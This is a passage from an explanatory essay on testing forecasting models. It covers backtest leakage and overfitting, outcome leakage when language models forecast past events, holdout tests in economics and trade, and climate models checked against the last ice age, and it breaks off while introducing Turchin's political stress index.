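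Each measure can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who correctly predicts every rare event but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, and so looks better.

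Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, but it can also be misleading. Giving each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which one will be chosen. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

### How the future leaks in

The population table is not a proper backtest, because it uses the United Nations' present estimates of past population, and a forecaster in 1960 had only the estimates of the time. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, so a proper backtest needs the data as first published. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer give the original figures, so a trading model tested on the year 2000 may receive earnings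 that no investor had seen at the time.

Information from the future can also get in through the model's design. The valley model does well in a backtest. Calibrating it on only the first three dates gives a cutting rate *h* of about 0.192, and the model then forecasts 908 people in year 400 and 475 in year 500. The house floors indicate 800 and 450, while a forecast of no change since year 300 would give 1,400 for both. But the modeller already knew that the population had fallen when choosing the equations, and possibly when choosing *m*.

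The model of English growth since the 1250s would have the same problem in a backtest from 1750, because its builders assumed turning points in the 1760s and 1810 that nobody could have known about then.

The choice of questions can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. Newspapers then write less about it, so a researcher who later draws up questions from news reports will probably not ask about its revenue that autumn, though a forecaster in 2024 might well have been asked about it.

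The hardest leakage to prevent comes from the modeller's own memory of the test period. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that any experienced financial researcher knows how markets performed in the years held back for testing, and may use that knowledge without realising it. Disguising the names and units might keep a modeller from recognising data from an obscure valley, but an economist would probably still recognise the 1929 crash.

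### The best of a hundred worthless models

A backtest without any leaks can still mislead if the modeller runs it on many versions of a model and reports the best. Suppose *N* independent versions have no skill at all, and the modeller measures each one's apparent skill in standard errors. Each result is then a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best result:

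$$E[\text{best of } N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N e}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(*x*) is the value that a normal draw stays below with probability *x*, *e* is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. For 100 versions, the expected maximum is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5, which a single worthless model would reach less than 1% of the time. For ten versions, the expected maximum is 1.57.

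Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above a safe asset's divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the standard error of its measured annual ratio is about 1 after one year of data and 1/√*y* after *y* years. Testing 45 independent versions of a strategy on five years of data is enough to raise the expected best Sharpe ratio to 1, even if every version's true ratio is zero.

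Versions of the same model usually resemble each other, so testing 100 of them amounts to fewer than 100 independent trials. But readers can't correct for the number of versions tried unless they know it, and Bailey and colleagues say that published backtests almost never include it. Requiring a model to pass a statistical check for overfitting doesn't help much either. If the check wrongly passes 5% of worthless models, a researcher can expect to find one that passes after about 20 attempts.

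Forecasting competitions have a related problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions about American politics in 2025, which forecasters answer before the 2024 presidential election. Someone who treats one candidate's victory as certain has roughly a 50% chance of beating every careful forecaster who allowed for both results. The winner of such a contest is therefore likely to be overconfident, and a single test period can't reveal this.

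### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues also devised a way to estimate whether picking the best version is useful. It requires the results of every version tried, but no knowledge of how the versions work.

1. Make a table with a column for each version and a row for each period, such as a day's profit or loss.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. They suggest 16.
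3. Use half the blocks for choosing a version and the other half for testing it. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each of these splits, find the version that did best on the first half, and see where it ranks among all versions on the second.
5. Count the share of splits in which that version ranks below the median on the second half. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

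Four blocks would give six splits. If the chosen version fell below the median in three of them, the probability would be 50%, and the modeller would have done as well by picking a version at random.

They tried the method on artificial data in which all versions were worthless except, in some cases, one.

| True Sharpe ratio of the best version | 100 versions, 1,000 days | 200 versions, 1,000 days | 100 versions, 2,000 days |
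|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 1 | 70–80% | 75–85% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 0–4% |

More versions increase the danger and more data reduce it. In the top row, the choice among worthless versions is right less often than the roughly half expected from luck. This is because Bailey and colleagues adjusted each worthless series so that its average over the whole record was exactly zero, so a version that did well in one half of the record had to do badly in the other. The same adjustment raises the figures in the other rows, making them too pessimistic for ordinary data.

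A second example avoids this. It uses about four years of daily prices generated as a random walk, in which past prices carry no information about future changes. The search covered 8,800 versions of a rule for trading on particular days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero, but the probability of backtest overfitting was 55%. Raising returns on the first five days of each month then added a real monthly pattern to the data. The best Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

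Bailey and colleagues prefer this to holding back one stretch of the record. A single stretch may be unusual, and holding one back doesn't account for how many versions the researcher tried. They cite advice against holding back data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly.

This method of estimating the probability of overfitting has limits, several of which its authors list. Leaving failed versions out of the table makes the result look better than it is. A high probability of overfitting may only mean that all the versions are about equally good. The calculation can't detect wrong data or unrealistic trading costs, and a modeller who searches for the version with the lowest probability of overfitting will overfit to that measure too.

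Many of the 12,870 splits use later blocks to choose a version and earlier ones to test it, so they don't imitate a forecast. Few historical records are long enough to cut into 16 blocks that aren't strongly related to their neighbours.

### Language models that may have read the outcome

Developers train language models on so much text that if a recent model is asked to "forecast" a 2023 election, the result may already be in its training data. Researchers still test these models on past events because waiting for new events takes months or years.

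Paleka and colleagues found that the answer to a backtesting question can sometimes be inferred from the question alone. For example, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a researcher already knows the answer in 2025, it must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set and 10% in another had answers that could be inferred this way. The researchers propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

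Many forecasting systems also search the web, with a filter that is supposed to exclude pages published after the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked these filters on about 390 questions. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one returned page directly revealed the answer. For example, a search limited to pages from before November 2021 returned a database of missile launches first published in 2017 but updated until 2023. Another page was an old article with recent headlines listed beside it.

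For 93 questions, at least one page leaked the answer or strong hints about it. On these questions, a language model that saw only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With the leaking pages, it scored 0.108.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters, the new results all but revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of questions, depending on the search service. One model scored 0.224 with the saved results and 0.080 with new results from the service that leaked the most (lower is better). Prediction-market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions, so a score of 0.080 is suspiciously good.

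The effect isn't always this large. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system whose builders used a language model to flag searches that revealed later information. Removing the flagged questions changed the Brier score by less than 0.001. El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect only on questions where they already knew the answer had leaked, so the average over all questions will be smaller. But the AIA result depends on how accurately the language model flagged leaks.

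Even with web search turned off, a model's answers can draw on outcomes recorded in its training text. The usual check for this leakage is to compare the model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which that text ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training text. Four still scored significantly better on the earlier of these questions, the pattern that auditors take as a sign of leakage. Training text can legitimately be more useful for predicting the months just after the cutoff than later ones, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this advantage from leakage.

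Even partial memory of an outcome makes a model's forecast much more accurate. If the memory moves the forecast halfway from the estimate the model would otherwise make to the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%. To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that the news-style documents given to one copy stated the outcomes. A single document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

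One proposed method for commercial models is to compare the model with a similar one whose training data can't include the outcomes, then add the estimated benefit of memory back to the error. This method found no significant leakage in five models, although it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1. A separate comparison with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models made in real time showed a jump of 0.078 at the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

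The evidence from economics is less alarming. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) studied models that estimate economic growth from statements by the US central bank. For comparison, they used models trained only on text from before a fixed date. Given only a date, even these models scored up to 0.64 at telling growth outcomes apart, where guessing scores 0.5, because they had learned something about the period. Most modern models recalled which years had strong growth, but any benefit to their GDP estimates was too small to detect in samples of this size.

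A simulation of consumers built on a language model gave a similar result. The model could recall the real consumer confidence index to within 2.2 points on average from undated inputs, but *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) found that its recall errors did not appear in the simulation's forecasts. A model can evidently recall an outcome without using it in a forecast, so a researcher has to check for both recall and use.

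Telling a model to forget later events does not reliably work. Zhang and Stadie cite earlier work in which models still recalled the information after such instructions. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, instead split the model's written reasoning into separate claims and checked when each became public. When the worst of three models used date-filtered search, 13.1% of the reasoning that drove its forecasts came from information published after the forecast date. Making the model redo its forecast without those claims cut the share to 1.8%, and its accuracy score fell only from 85.4 to 83.9 out of 100. Saving search results before the outcome, as Tao and colleagues did, prevents leaks more reliably, but researchers can't do it for events that are already over.

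### Later years of the same episode

The valley model's good forecasts for years 400 and 500 depended on people still cutting wood at the same rate as in the first 300 years. More forecasts like these would not reveal the rate in a second valley. The backtest score therefore does not account for differences between episodes, which a modeller can measure only by holding out whole cases.

Repeating the backtest from many dates doesn't solve this problem. All six hyperbolic forecasts in the population table were too high, but this is probably closer to one failure than six, because growth was slowing in ways the model left out and each new forecast repeated the mistake. A run of successes can be just as repetitive. Bailey and colleagues warn that if conditions change only after the record ends, their method can't detect a strategy that depends on the old conditions.

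A backtest can still reveal changes *within* an episode, as it did in the population example. An ordinary fit to the whole record may hide these changes.

### Wrong models that forecast well

Central banks have often judged their DSGE models of the economy by how well they forecast. Edge and Gürkaynak report on VoxEU that forecasting well relative to other methods was taken as evidence that the models reliably captured how the economy behaves. Minford, Xu and Zhou (2015) tested that inference in *How good are out of sample forecasting tests on DSGE models?*

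They treated the Smets-Wouters model as the true economy and used it to generate 1,000 artificial histories of 200 quarters each. They then made false versions by moving the model's parameters alternately up and down by a fixed percentage. Each version forecast output growth, inflation and interest rates over the last 67 quarters. So did a vector autoregression, a purely statistical model that predicts each series from recent values of all of them. A version failed if its errors, relative to the statistical model's, were above the level that the true model's would stay below 95% of the time.

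They compared this with an in-sample test called indirect inference, which simulates many histories from a model and checks whether the relationships between the series in the actual data fall within the simulated range. The table shows how often each test rejected the model.

| Error in the parameters | Forecasts 1 year ahead | Forecasts 2 years ahead | In-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
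| 3% | 9% | 5% | 52% |
| 5% | 15% | 6% | 87% |
| 10% | 36% | 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 91% | 100% |

A model with every parameter wrong by 10% passed the one-year forecasting test nearly two-thirds of the time. Models with parameter errors of up to about 7% forecast at least as well, on average, as the statistical model.

Minford and colleagues' explanation is that the error terms in a DSGE model absorb whatever its equations miss. The forecaster re-estimates the pattern in these errors every quarter and projects it forward, so the projected errors make up for some of a false model's faults. This may be good enough for forecasting next year's inflation, but it is much less useful to a government planning a tax that has never been tried.

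They conclude that an in-sample test is the better way to find a well-specified model, and that a model which passes it will almost certainly forecast well too. This is right within their experiment, but the experiment's design favours the in-sample test in several ways. All the false models had the correct equations with the wrong numbers, whereas someone modelling a real economy or a vanished society may have left out the main cause. The artificial economy also never changed, so a model that fitted its past was bound to fit its future. In the World Economic Forum's *How to measure the quality of macroeconomic models*, Minford accepts that a different assumed model might give different results.

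Minford and colleagues also fixed the false parameters in advance, so the 100% rejection rate in the table doesn't apply to a model that someone has revised until its simulated histories resemble the real one. A forecasting test has less power, but the revisions can't have produced its result if the modeller made them without using the later data.

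## Testing on other cases and under changed conditions

A backtest evaluates a model only within a single episode. To find out how well the model works in a different valley or economy, the modeller has to use it to predict what happens there.

### Leaving out one case at a time

A modeller who has records from several cases can use leave-one-case-out testing, which means calibrating the model on all but one case, predicting the omitted case, and repeating until each case has been omitted once. Leaving out single years is a much easier test because neighbouring years are so alike.

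Suppose archaeologists find five valleys where the valley model is exactly right. All five start with 400 settlers and have the same values of *r* and *m*, and only the cutting rate *h* differs. For each valley, the modeller forecasts the peak population using the geometric mean of the other four cutting rates. The last column gives the average peak of the other four valleys, as a benchmark that doesn't use the model.

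| Cutting rate *h* | Actual peak | Model's forecast | Average of the other peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,420 | 1,240 | 1,340 |
| 0.13 | 1,950 | 1,300 | 1,460 |
| 0.20 | 1,420 | 1,410 | 1,590 |
| 0.31 | 1,070 | 1,520 | 1,680 |
| 0.40 | 930 | 1,590 | 1,720 |

The model's predictions are off by 590 people on average, and the benchmark's by 630. The model's equations are perfect, but it is only slightly more accurate than the benchmark because the modeller doesn't know how much wood the people of the fifth valley will cut. All of the model's error comes from variance between episodes, which a single record can't reveal.

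If the modeller calibrates *h* separately in each valley, all five curves match exactly, but they are not successful predictions because the modeller used each valley's own data to set *h*. Resetting every parameter for every new case turns the test back into a fit, as happened when analysts fitted new coefficients of Lanchester's laws to each battle.

The modeller may reset some parameters for the new valley, using anything that can be measured there without looking at its population history, such as the number of settlers or the regrowth of trees on cleared plots. Parameters that could otherwise be learned only from the outcome have to be estimated from the other cases, though not necessarily as a plain average. If people with better axes cut more wood, the modeller can estimate that relationship from four valleys and apply it to the axes found in the fifth. A rule that gave *h* to within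 10% would also put the forecast peak within about 10%, which would be a large improvement.

The modeller should decide what to reset before seeing any scores. Valleys that traded with each other or went through the same drought should be left out together, because one valley's history contains information about the other's outcome. Even then, a modeller who knew all five histories when writing the equations has an advantage that changing which valleys are left out cannot remove.

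### When the rules change

All five valleys obeyed the same rules, but governments often need forecasts for rules that nobody has lived under. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the forecasting models of the time couldn't provide them. People's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so relationships estimated under an old policy may not hold under a new one. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, he concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

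Inflation provides a simple example. Suppose output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected:

$$y = 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. For decades inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, and people have expected 2%. An economist who plots output against inflation finds that each extra point of inflation goes with an extra half point of output. The government then raises inflation to 6% permanently. The old relationship implies that output will be 2% above normal, but once people expect 6%, inflation no longer exceeds expectations and output returns to normal. More data from before the change would have made the economist more confident in the wrong forecast.

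To predict the effects of an untried policy, such as a new tax, structural modellers recommend estimating people's preferences and assuming that the new rules leave those preferences unchanged. Todd and Wolpin (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this assumption structural invariance and show how economists can use it to predict the effects of an untried welfare programme.

To put numbers on their example, suppose a woman has $100 a week from other sources and could earn $400. A proposed programme would pay her $150 if she didn't work, so she would choose between $500 with a job and $250 without one. Without any such programme, another woman has $250 a week from other sources and could earn $250, so she already faces the same choice. If the two women have the same tastes, the second woman's decision today shows what the first would do under the programme.

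The comparison fails if claiming welfare carries a stigma. Data from before the programme can't show how strong the stigma is, because nobody could claim yet. A parameter that looks fundamental can also depend on policy. In Lucas's own theory of inflation, the 0.5 would shrink if inflation became more erratic, because people would infer less from any one price rise.

The economist Daniel McFadden ran an early test before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area. He used commuters' choices between cars and buses to estimate how they weighed time against money. His model predicted that 6.3% of commuters would take the train, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual share was 6.2%. McFadden later said his team had been lucky to get so close, given the margin of error.

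### Holding out one side of a trial

In a randomised trial, some people get a new policy and others, chosen at random, don't. A modeller can calibrate a model on one group and use it to predict outcomes in the other.

The best-known example is PROGRESA, a programme that began paying poor rural families in Mexico in 1997 if their children attended school. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to take part or serve as controls. Payments averaged about a quarter of family income, and attendance rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the children's age and sex.

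Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of parents' decisions using data from the control villages, where families received no subsidy. The model could still predict the subsidy's effect, because a child who goes to school gives up a wage. School therefore costs a family more where children can earn more, and a subsidy reduces that cost. In their original 2006 paper, they reported that the predicted effects tracked those measured in the trial.

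They also used the model to design a better programme. Nearly all children attended grades 3 to 5 anyway, so they simulated ending the payments for those grades and raising the payments for grades 6 to 9 by about 45%. In the simulation, the share of girls finishing ninth grade rose by a further 3.4 percentage points, and the share of boys by 3.8, at roughly the same cost. The trial couldn't test this forecast, because every family in it faced the same schedule of payments. The trial's support for the model makes the forecast more believable, but the forecast still depends on parents responding to larger payments as the equations imply.

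Other tests of this kind gave mixed results. In an Indian trial, 60 of 120 schools paid teachers according to their attendance. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan estimated several versions of a model from those schools and predicted attendance in the other 60. Two versions predicted it about equally well, so the test narrowed the choice but couldn't decide between them. In Canada, Lise, Seitz and Smith calibrated a model of job search on welfare recipients who hadn't been offered a temporary earnings supplement, then predicted how many people would find work among those who had been offered it. The predictions were very good for British Columbia but less accurate for New Brunswick, even though the model had separate parameter values for each province.

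The standard demand model clearly failed in a study of PROGRESA's extension to cities, which compared similar localities with and without the programme. Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, and the model implied that the payments would lower that share. The share rose instead. Angelucci and Attanasio, who ran the study, suspected this was because the money went to women, while the model treats a household as a single decision-maker. In households headed by single women, the model's parameters stayed stable after the programme began, which fits their explanation.

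Randomisation leaves the two groups differing in little except the policy, so these trials can isolate how people respond to it. For the same reason, they can't show how the parameters would differ in another country or decade.

### Predicting Texas

Trials are also rare and expensive. In *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, Keane and Wolpin (2005) looked for a similar contrast in ordinary survey data, using the large differences in welfare benefits between American states. Between 1967 and 1990, a mother with one child and no other income could get an average of $654 a month in Michigan but $377 in Texas, in 1987 New York prices. They estimated their models on young women in California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio, and held out Texas because it was the least generous of the six states with the most women in the survey.

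In their structural model, a woman decides every six months whether to study, work, marry, become pregnant or claim welfare, considering how each choice will affect her later life. They compared it with four versions of a multinomial logit, a statistical model that relates the probability of each choice to a woman's circumstances without representing her aims. The table averages each model's errors, in percentage points, for welfare, work, pregnancy and schooling across white, Black and Hispanic women.

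| Model | Five states | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Logit, one benefit measure and its state average | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Logit, one benefit measure and state constants | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Logit, five benefit measures and state constants | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Logit, five benefit measures and their state averages | 3.4 | 42.5 |

On the five states used for estimation, the models are almost impossible to tell apart, although a standard significance test on those states strongly favoured including the extra benefit measures. In Texas, the last logit predicted that the great majority of women would be on welfare, but the true share was below 10% in every age group Keane and Wolpin reported. The state averages in that logit take only five sets of values, one for each state. However many women the survey covered, it therefore supplied only five cases for estimating the effects of five averages,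 much like the polynomial with five coefficients that passed through all five house-floor estimates.

The two logits with the lowest errors had an advantage because they give each state its own constants to account for its differences, and Keane and Wolpin estimated the constants for Texas from Texan data. The simplest logit had no such advantage and did about as well as the structural model. Neither result strongly favours structural modelling. Among Black women in their late twenties, for example, the structural model predicted that 17.7% would be on welfare in Texas. The actual figure was 7.3%, compared with 21.6% in the other five states.

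Keane and Wolpin then asked what would happen if the five states cut their benefits to the Texan level. The logit with one benefit measure and state constants, which had predicted Texas well, implied that more women would claim. Among white women in their late twenties, it predicted that the share on welfare would rise from 4.5% to 17.1% and the share in work would fall from 79% to 49%. The model had the effect of benefits in the wrong direction. The Texan constants had probably hidden this error in the earlier test, because fitting them to Texas puts the forecasts at about the right level whatever effect the model gives to benefits.

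The structural model's results were much more sensible. It predicted that the share on welfare would fall from 7.1% to 5.8% and the share in work would rise from 69.7% to 71.1%. Keane and Wolpin strongly expected welfare to fall, work to rise by no more than welfare fell, and schooling not to drop. Every logit violated at least one of these expectations, which is the main reason Keane and Wolpin prefer the structural model. By their own figures, however, the structural model also slightly violated the expectation about work, which rose by 1.4 points in this group while welfare fell by 1.3.

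More seriously, the five states never adopted Texan benefits, so there is no outcome to compare with the forecasts. Keane and Wolpin say that the structural model's economic assumptions constrain it to give reasonable forecasts of this kind. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the logits, which could give unreasonable forecasts and did, but it adds little support for the structural model. Predicting each of the six states in turn would have added more support.

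### Whether to hold data back

Leaving out Texas also meant estimating the models from less data. An ideal Bayesian, who chooses the equations and parameter ranges before seeing any outcome, would consider this a waste of data, because the Bayes factor already penalises flexibility.

Modellers usually try a version, see where it fits poorly, change it, and report the final one. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* (Schorfheide and Wolpin, 2013) examines how this affects a decision-maker who relies on them. In its example, an official has run a trial of a school subsidy on 1,000 households, half of which received a subsidy of 2 units, and wants to know what a subsidy of 4 units would do. Two modellers offer rival theories, and the official rewards them for fit.

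If both modellers see all the data, both drop the assumption that connects the subsidy's effect to the effects of household characteristics, because their models fit better without it. But the official hired them to use that connection. Without it, their estimates are just the simple difference between the two groups, which the official could have calculated alone.

The official could instead withhold some of the outcomes, ask each modeller to predict the effect that the trial measured, and pay them by the logarithmic score, under which they expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. After choosing between the models, the official would give the modellers the withheld outcomes so that they could re-estimate their parameters using all the data.

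In Schorfheide and Wolpin's simulation, withholding data greatly reduced the official's losses from bad forecasts. Withholding half the data worked best, provided that half was one of the trial's two groups in full. When the subsidy had a large effect, this method picked the better model almost every time, compared with at most about 85% of the time when the modellers saw an equal mixture of both groups. A modeller who sees only one group has to predict what happens under a different policy, which is what the official needs a model to do.

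The exact figures depend on a very simple artificial setup, and Schorfheide and Wolpin only conjecture that the result holds more widely. The result also depends on the modellers being unable to see the withheld data, but in practice researchers usually hold back data they already have.

### Trade models and NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Economists had forecast its effects with applied general equilibrium models, which represent the households and industries of several countries and the goods that industries buy from each other. The modeller chooses parameter values that reproduce one year's production and trade, then cuts the tariffs and recalculates everything. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* summarised four teams' results, which put the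 welfare gain at 2 to 5% of GDP for Mexico and about 0.1% for the United States.

Predicted welfare gains are hard to check, but predicted changes in trade can be compared with public figures. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared the predictions of three of the most prominent models with what happened. He found that the models had "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade and missed much of the pattern across industries. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, report that the correlation between predicted and actual changes was often negative, meaning that industries with high forecasts tended to do worse than those with low ones.

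Many other things happened in those years, including Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95, so one agreement might be an unrepresentative test. Kehoe and colleagues therefore tested a standard model, which governments still used, on eight export flows from four later agreements: the United States with Australia and with Chile, and China with Chile and with New Zealand. They compared the model with a simple rule that an industry's exports will grow more if a larger share of them consists of products hardly traded before the agreement. They defined these as the products with the smallest sales that together made up 10% of trade.

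| Test | Model | Average correlation, model | Average correlation, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four later agreements, eight flows | Standard | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| NAFTA, six flows | Newer, with trade costs | −0.01 | 0.33 |

The simple rule beat the standard model for all eight flows. Caliendo and Parro built the newer model after NAFTA but calibrated it to data from before the agreement. Its performance was erratic, with a correlation of 0.54 for American exports to Mexico and −0.68 for Mexican exports to Canada. It beat the rule for three of the six flows. Removing the links between industries, supposedly a main strength of these models, made almost no difference on average.

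The comparison slightly favors the rule. Kehoe and colleagues left out American petroleum exports to Chile, which soared because of fracking, and Australian beef, which was affected by a quota and by price rises linked to mad cow disease. Both exclusions are sensible, but the researchers knew the outcomes when they made them. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the overall size of the forecast is right. Even so, a model that accounts for tariffs, production and supply chains should be able to beat a rule that uses none of them.

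The standard models probably failed in large part because they attribute low imports to fixed preferences and production methods. If Canadians buy almost no Mexican furniture, the calibrated model gives them almost no taste for it. With a price elasticity of 5, removing a 10% tariff raises imports in the model by about 60%, whether they start at $1,000 or $1 billion, so a tiny trade stays tiny. But Mexico's exports to Canada of products it had hardly sold there before grew by 206% relative to GDP between 1992 and 2006, while its other exports to Canada grew by 56%. The cost of entering a new market apparently explains part of what the models treated as a lasting taste. Lucas's criticism therefore applies to structural models too if a parameter labelled "preferences" is really something else.

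The same type of model has also succeeded in predicting the effects of a tax change, though that success evidently didn't carry over to trade. Kehoe and colleagues cite a model that predicted the effects of a Spanish tax reform. When economists checked its predictions some years later, they found that it had done well overall.

### Climate models and the last ice age

Climate modellers have good measurements of only one century of warming on one planet, but they also have evidence about much older climates, in which the same physics operated under very different conditions.

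How much a model warms depends mainly on two quantities. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by things like carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is a forcing of about 3.7 watts. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{eventual warming} = \text{sensitivity} \times \frac{\text{forcing}}{3.7}$$

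The positive forcing from greenhouse gases is well known. Aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel, reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, but the amount of warming they have cancelled is not known exactly. Total forcing over the twentieth century is therefore uncertain, and the temperature record mostly constrains the product of forcing and sensitivity. Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island had the same problem with α and β. The table shows two simplified models.

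| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2°C | 4°C |
| Assumed twentieth-century forcing | 2 watts | 1 watt |
| Eventual warming from that forcing | 1.1°C | 1.1°C |
| Cooling in the last ice age, at −8 watts | 4.3°C | 8.6°C |

Both models match the twentieth century equally well, but they disagree by a factor of two about the effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

In *Twentieth Century Climate Model Response and Climate Sensitivity* (2007), Jeffrey Kiehl found this pattern in real climate models. Models with widely different sensitivities all reproduced the observed warming, but the total human forcing in their simulations differed by a factor of two, and the more sensitive models tended to have less of it. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. This doesn't prove that anyone adjusted the aerosols to match the observed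 warming. Forster and colleagues (2013) found no significant relationship between sensitivity and forcing in the next generation of models, some of which warmed too much.

The coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, is a useful second case because there were no industrial aerosols to offset an error in sensitivity. Carbon dioxide was about a third lower than before industrialisation, and ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. Researchers can estimate the forcing from air bubbles in old ice and from the traces the ice sheets left. It was large, roughly −8 watts per square metre, so models with different sensitivities should give clearly different temperatures.

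Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran this test on CESM2, a leading American climate model with a sensitivity above 5°C. Under ice-age conditions, it simulated more than 11°C of cooling. Tierney and colleagues (2020) had estimated the real cooling at about 6°C from chemical traces in marine sediments, and Annan and colleagues later estimated it at 4.5°C. Although these estimates differ, both are far below the model's result. Zhu and colleagues concluded that CESM2 and other models with similarly high sensitivity probably predict too much future warming.

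The failure also helped the modelers find the fault in the model's treatment of clouds. In 2022 they removed an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles in clouds and shortened the time steps in the cloud calculations. The model's climate sensitivity fell to about 4°C and most of the excess ice-age cooling disappeared, yet the revised model still reproduced twentieth-century warming well. The modern record alone had not exposed the problem. They have now used the ice age to calibrate the model, so the new version needs a test on another past climate, preferably a warm one. Clouds may also respond differently in a colder world, so the ice age can't determine sensitivity precisely.

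Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 climate projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed, and judged 10 of them consistent. When they allowed for the difference between the forcing assumed in each projection and the forcing that occurred, the number rose to 14. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for instance, was too warm mainly because he had assumed higher emissions of methane and other industrial gases than occurred.

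Someone planning sea walls in 1988 needed to know the temperature itself, so the relevant score for them is 10 out of 17. The higher score measures how well the models represented the climate's response separately from emissions, which depend on economics and politics. The record is impressive, but the 17 projections cover overlapping years on the same planet, so they are far from 17 independent tests.

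## Forecasts recorded before the outcome: political unrest and AI progress

James Hansen published his climate projection in 1988, before the warming it predicted, so he could not have fitted his model to that warming. A backtest only approximates this, because the modeller has already lived through the test period and statistical offices have since revised the data. A dated public forecast avoids both problems because the outcome doesn't exist yet, but it can't be checked until the outcome occurs.

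A forecast also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose the valley's modeller predicts that the next dig will find "a smaller population" in year 600 than in year 500. A count of 430 people would fit this forecast, and so would a count of 20. A more useful forecast specifies the quantity and how it will be measured (people, estimated from house floors as before), the date, and a probability, such as an 80% chance of between 150 and 280 people. It also states what result would make the modeller abandon the model, perhaps a count above 600. It identifies the exact version of the model too, because a modeller with several versions can later point to whichever did best.

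A public record makes it harder to drop a bad forecast quietly, but readers may still hear mostly about the forecasters who turned out to be right, some of whom were lucky.

### Turchin's letter of 2010

In February 2010 *Nature* published a letter from Peter Turchin, a population ecologist who had turned to history. He expected political instability to grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020. He also pointed to stagnating wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees, and rapidly growing public debt. He argued that such trends had preceded unrest in earlier societies.

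The theory behind the letter began with the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on early modern revolutions, and Turchin extended it to other societies, including ancient Rome. His model combines three pressures into an index of political stress:

$$\Psi = \text{mass mobilisation} \times \text{elite mobilisation} \times \text{state fiscal distress}$$

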